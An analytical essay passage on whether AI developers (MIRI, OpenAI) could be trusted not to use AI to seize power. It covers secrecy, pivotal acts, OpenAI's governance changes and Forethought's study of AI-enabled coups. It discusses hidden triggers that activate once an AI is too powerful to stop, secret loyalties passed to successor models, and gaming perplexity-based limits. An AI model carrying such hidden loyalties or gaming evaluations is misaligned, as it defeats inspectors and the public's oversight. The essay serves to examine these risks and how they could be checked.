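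Hanson commented that people like to collect stories of times they resisted a temptation, and that a new chief who was abusing his power might have dozens of such stories. Yudkowsky agreed that a handful of anecdotes, without a systematic record from neutral observers, was no reason to trust anybody as a tyrant. He ranked the author of a working constitution far above the wisest king. CEV was meant to be something like a constitution, but by this standard the Institute had little to show outsiders, because it had published a design for giving power away without ever having held any.

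### Why not take the crown?

One reader asked why Yudkowsky would not take power himself, since an altruist with more power can do more good. Someone else argued that if power corrupts everyone, Yudkowsky would be no worse than any other ruler, and probably a little better because he knew the danger.

Phil Goetz, a frequent critic in the comments, collected these remarks and called them "Very Bad Things to say to someone who wants to construct the first AI". Other readers tried to answer them. One pointed out that refusing power does not always leave it for somebody worse, since nobody became king of America when Washington declined. Another said that a ruler corrupted by power also betrays his earlier goals, so even a selfish person has a reason to hold back. A third mentioned Marcus Aurelius, a thoughtful and able emperor who left Rome to his disastrous son Commodus.

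Washington's example is the best of these answers, but it does not suit the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky forecast. A team that declined power would only leave it to the next team, and so would lose one of the best reasons for refusing it. Yudkowsky tried to keep to ordinary moral rules because he did not fully trust his own judgement. He would not, for example, steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. A reader asked what would happen to this policy as the consequences grew, and in the Institute's case they were as large as possible.

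Shulman added that people differ in how they respond to power, and that institutions such as Silicon Valley, elections and the Chinese Communist Party select different kinds of people to hold it. He also thought that ambitious people benefit from ideologies that justify almost any means by a distant reward, because a believer can keep gathering power and put off the good deeds. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, seemed to him particularly suited to this, especially when human extinction was at stake. That describes the Institute's outlook quite closely. Outsiders therefore could not rely on the nobility of its cause for reassurance, though this is no evidence that anyone there was hungry for power.

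Some readers also doubted that Acton's saying applied only to humans. One, called Constant, argued that morality develops among people of roughly equal strength, who have to compromise, and that any agent that becomes strong enough can stop compromising, whatever its psychology. Goetz suspected that Yudkowsky was crediting all Friendly AIs with a quality that might belong only to one that ruled without competitors. These arguments are weaker against a machine whose sole goal is to carry out humanity's considered wishes, because it would have no separate interests to impose. But outsiders would need to know that the builders had given it that goal.

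### Checking the machine

A reader of Yudkowsky's posts on corruption objected that AIs "are programmed by corrupted humans". The reader asked whether Yudkowsky really expected to check all the source code and outwit the sort of people who win contests for writing programs that disguise what they do.

Testing the finished machine might not catch such a trick either. Suppose a programmer hides an instruction that takes effect in one situation in a million. Inspectors who try 100,000 situations at random have about a 10% chance of finding it. If the instruction takes effect only after the AI has become too powerful to stop, no earlier test will trigger it unless the inspectors can fool the AI about its circumstances.

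Yudkowsky had mentioned that rival projects might make binding agreements and enforce them by examining each other's source code or by continuous monitoring. Such agreements would have to come before the takeoff, and the project would have to let inspectors in, which is hard to reconcile with his remark to Hanson that a team could keep its work secure for two years. A few weeks earlier, in an exchange with Hanson about leaks from projects to emulate human brains, Shulman had said that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and that armies keep them for much longer when their people believe in the cause. He thought the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union largely because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, whereas it kept its secrets from the Nazis more successfully.

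These examples make two years of secrecy plausible, but they also suggest that true believers keep secrets most reliably. An insider on a team of true believers like this one is therefore the least likely to warn outsiders of a broken promise.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a team to correct itself. Effective altruists discussing the question, drawing on Kantrowitz, pointed out that a secret project cuts itself off from people who could find its mistakes, and that insiders who disagree about its direction cannot easily call in outside experts. A programmer who thought a colleague had tampered with the AI's goal could appeal only to other colleagues. One commenter complained that people who withhold information for the public good are asking the public to judge them by their reputation, and that public conduct is weak evidence of private aims. "The only way to solve this issue is by means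 of transparency", the commenter wrote. Publishing the design would let outsiders look for hidden instructions, but it would also help the careless builders whom the Institute feared.

Hanson proposed a different way to involve outsiders. He thought AI developers should have to prove, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for plausible harm, just as he thought people should be allowed to keep pit bulls only if they could pay for any injuries. An insurer with its own money at stake would have good reason to test the product and slow its development. This works for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could cover the loss of the whole future, and nobody would be able to claim the money.

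### Karnofsky's doubts about competence

Outsiders also had to ask whether the Institute could do what it promised. Yudkowsky had written in December 2008 that "Good intentions are not only common, they're cheap". He thought good researchers stood out because they understood that a single misstep could be fatal.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the Institute to donors. He imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence with a goal it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disaster above 90%. He said he had no tight argument for this figure, but he quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who noted that even after decades of practice, cryptographers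 often prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security wrongly. Karnofsky added that the AI might have the right goal but a faulty picture of the world, and that the fault might not emerge until the AI had already greatly changed its surroundings.

On these figures, being surer of the team's honesty would make little difference. Suppose outsiders are 95% sure that the team is honest, and think an honest team has a 10% chance of success. The chance that the team keeps its promise is then 9.5%. Complete certainty about its honesty would raise that only to 10%. Someone who accepted Karnofsky's estimate would have good reason to stop the launch even if they suspected nobody of wanting to rule.

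Karnofsky also saw no specific evidence that the Institute's staff were well suited to the task, and he thought it had, or once had, several traits of an ineffective organisation. Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the Institute's favour. Such frankness is a mildly good sign for outsiders, but it does not fix the problems Muehlhauser admitted.

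Karnofsky thought developers should consider building tools instead of agents. Google Maps compares many routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. A very advanced tool would similarly report which action scored highest and why, and would have no goal that gave it a reason to deceive its users. People could examine its reasoning and even use the tool to work out how to build a safe agent.

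If such a tool is possible, outsiders have less reason to fear the machine but may have more reason to fear its owner, because whoever holds the tool gets its advice. Karnofsky considered that somebody rushing for power might turn a tool into an agent. He thought such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and was unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness. He therefore expected security measures against dangerous launches to do more good than the theory. This position was fairly close to Hibbard's call for regulation.

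### How the Institute's plans changed

In 2018 the Institute, by then called MIRI, became more secretive. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it specifically decided to publish. MIRI feared that its results might help others build dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to be free to pursue ideas without first worrying about that risk.

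Some readers later thought it crazy that colleagues could not tell each other about certain projects. Another replied that this was normal at military contractors, where employees pass background checks and discuss secrets only with people who need to know them. The comparison shows that MIRI's rules were not bizarre. But a military contractor's government customer can inspect its secret work, and MIRI had no comparable overseer. By the end of 2020 MIRI had reported that the research had largely failed. MIRI had not been hiding a superintelligence, but outsiders had to take its word for that at the time.

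People around MIRI talked about a "pivotal act", in which one team would use a limited but powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, for instance by destroying the world's GPUs. This was much like an idea from years earlier, when a reader discussing Hanson's ring of power said that he would use absolute power only to stop an evil person from getting it.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had once worked at MIRI, criticised the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He thought that planning to shut down every other project by force, even without violence, would damage any institution that adopted the plan, because outsiders would have good reason to distrust it. He also thought the argument for such plans had a gap, because even if the world needs a result that ends the danger, many institutions might produce it over time instead of one team producing it in a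 single act. His criticism resembles Hanson's in "Total Tech Wars", although Critch took the danger of AI as seriously as MIRI did.

A pivotal act also requires more trust in the builders than CEV would have. Under CEV, the programmers were to lose all special power after the final step. Yudkowsky later advised beginning with an AI that carries out a limited task, which means an AI that keeps obeying its operators. A LessWrong commenter thought that an obedient AI in the hands of powerful people carried about the same technical risk as an AI that acts morally by itself, but a greater risk of goals going bad, because power corrupts humans and a moral AI might protect them from this. Yudkowsky's change of mind may have made the engineering easier, but it left the operators with the kind of power that Acton warned tends to corrupt.

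He later gave up on any team doing this soon. In 2022 he wrote that there was too little time to get CEV right on the first try. In *Time* in 2023, he called for an international halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In their 2025 book, he and Soares argue for a treaty that would bar everyone, including MIRI, from trying to build a superintelligence.

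The original charge does not fit this plan, because MIRI now wants everyone to be forbidden to build the machine it was accused of wanting to rule through. The change is also some evidence that the earlier promise was sincere, since people who wanted power for themselves would have little reason to campaign for a ban that binds them too. A sceptic could answer that MIRI had no chance of winning the race by then, so it gave up very little.

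A halt would require people to trust governments instead of programmers. In a debate about such agreements, one reader said that if nuclear weapons did not exist, he would want the United States to get them as soon as possible, because any other country that promised to abstain might work on them in secret. In 2008 James Miller, an economist who took part in the debate, had described the same problem for the American and Chinese militaries. Both might prefer that everyone go slowly, but each would do better by hurrying, whatever the other did.

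Inspectors can help break this trap because they don't have to judge anyone's motives. Large AI systems need many specialised chips, which take up space and use a lot of electricity, so a treaty can count and limit them. Secret improvements in software would make the count less useful, since each chip could then do more. Enforcement could also lead to the kind of war Hanson feared, because a state that refused to close a data centre might be attacked. But that state would at least know the rule in advance, and the governments enforcing it would have to obey it too.

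### OpenAI's promise to benefit everyone

The Institute never came close to building a superintelligence, so nobody knows how well it would have kept its promise. OpenAI made a similar promise. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, and it became one of the most powerful AI companies in the world.

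Within two years the founders were worried about each other. In September 2017, while they were discussing how to set up a company that could raise more money, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that was later disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Writing for himself and Brockman, Sutskever said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create one, and for the same reason he objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AI, but his conduct in the negotiations suggested that control mattered a great deal to him. Sutskever also asked Altman why he was so keen to be chief executive.

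These men knew one another, shared a stated goal and could read the same documents, yet they did not consider a promise enough. Outsiders had much less information for judging whether to trust one.

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, after Musk had left the board. The Charter says that OpenAI's main duty is to humanity and commits it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, so an outsider could hardly ever prove that OpenAI had broken this second commitment.

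The following year it created a company that could take investors' money, with the nonprofit in control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him resigned. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, much as Yudkowsky's programmers were to have the power to stop their AI, but it could not make the dismissal last against opposition from staff and investors. The outcome does not show whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

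OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The reorganisation also removed the limits on investors' returns. If the company earns as much as its founders once imagined, most of the money above the old limits, which would have gone to the nonprofit, will now go to other shareholders. The Foundation can receive more shares if the company's value rises far enough. OpenAI can fairly say that the nonprofit still has formal control and far more money than before, but critics have a fair objection that this is not what OpenAI promised under the earlier structure.

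Musk argued in his lawsuit that OpenAI had abandoned the purpose he had given it money for. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided that the dispute should go to a jury. A court can decide what the founders promised Musk and whether he complained in time, but it is much harder for a court to decide whether a company has kept a promise to all of humanity, because humanity signed no contract and cannot sue. The attorneys general represent only the public of their own states in such matters.

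OpenAI's history supports Hibbard's expectation that wealthy organisations would end up controlling the work, whatever researchers intended. To compete, the Institute would probably also have needed billions of dollars, and investors would have wanted something in return. OpenAI's history also shows that a founding promise can change step by step, with a reasonable explanation at each step.

OpenAI's history is much weaker evidence about the people at the Institute. They never faced these temptations, and they had planned to write their promise into the AI's goal, where investors could not renegotiate it later. It is also a single case, and people study it because OpenAI succeeded. An organisation that gave up the race to keep its promise would attract far less attention.

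### Hidden loyalties

Building the promise into the machine protects it from later investors, but somebody could corrupt the machine. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined how a small group might use AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do their work, a leader needs far fewer willing people.

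The study is concerned with three dangers:

- A head of state or company executive might openly build AI systems that obey only him.
- Somebody might give the systems a secret loyalty that outsiders do not notice.
- A few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves, and so gain an advantage in planning, persuasion or cyberattack that nobody else can match.

Secret loyalties are a modern version of the hidden instructions that Yudkowsky's reader asked about. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a system secretly loyal to one executive could pass that loyalty on to later generations, a risk the reader did not mention. Inspectors who examined only the newest system might find that nobody had written the loyalty into it.

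Forethought's researchers recommended that companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and that they let outside experts check those systems for hidden loyalties. They also recommended strong security against tampering, and giving several parties access to the most powerful capabilities so that no small group had them alone. Most of these measures need to be in place early, while those doing the checking can still make a company change course.

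The study analyzes what could happen and does not accuse any particular company. It also does not assume that one project suddenly outpaces the rest of the world, so people who reject Yudkowsky's hard takeoff may still find it persuasive. CEV would need the same checks, because a programmer could publish a flawless description of the procedure while secretly giving his own wishes a million times the weight of anyone else's, and the machine would still appear to consult everybody.

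### Limits that companies could share

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Pachocki suggested using perplexity as the measure, on which better models score lower.

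On the same day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimated effect is small, but Anthropic did not wait for its rivals before delaying.

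A shared limit could address some of Hanson's worry about the race, because a company that expects its rivals to slow down has less reason to hurry. It will work only if each company can tell whether the others are complying. Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, offered on 4 December to collaborate with OpenAI, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable while keeping the model's perplexity above the agreed minimum.

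Outside inspectors could help by choosing the tests and running them on unreleased models. They would need access before and during training, since a company that wanted to break the agreement would use a private model. If the leading companies set the limits among themselves, they would be governing a technology that affects everyone, and smaller rivals might suspect them of protecting their own position. The public would have better reason to trust the limits if people outside the industry helped set them and could stop a company that exceeded them.
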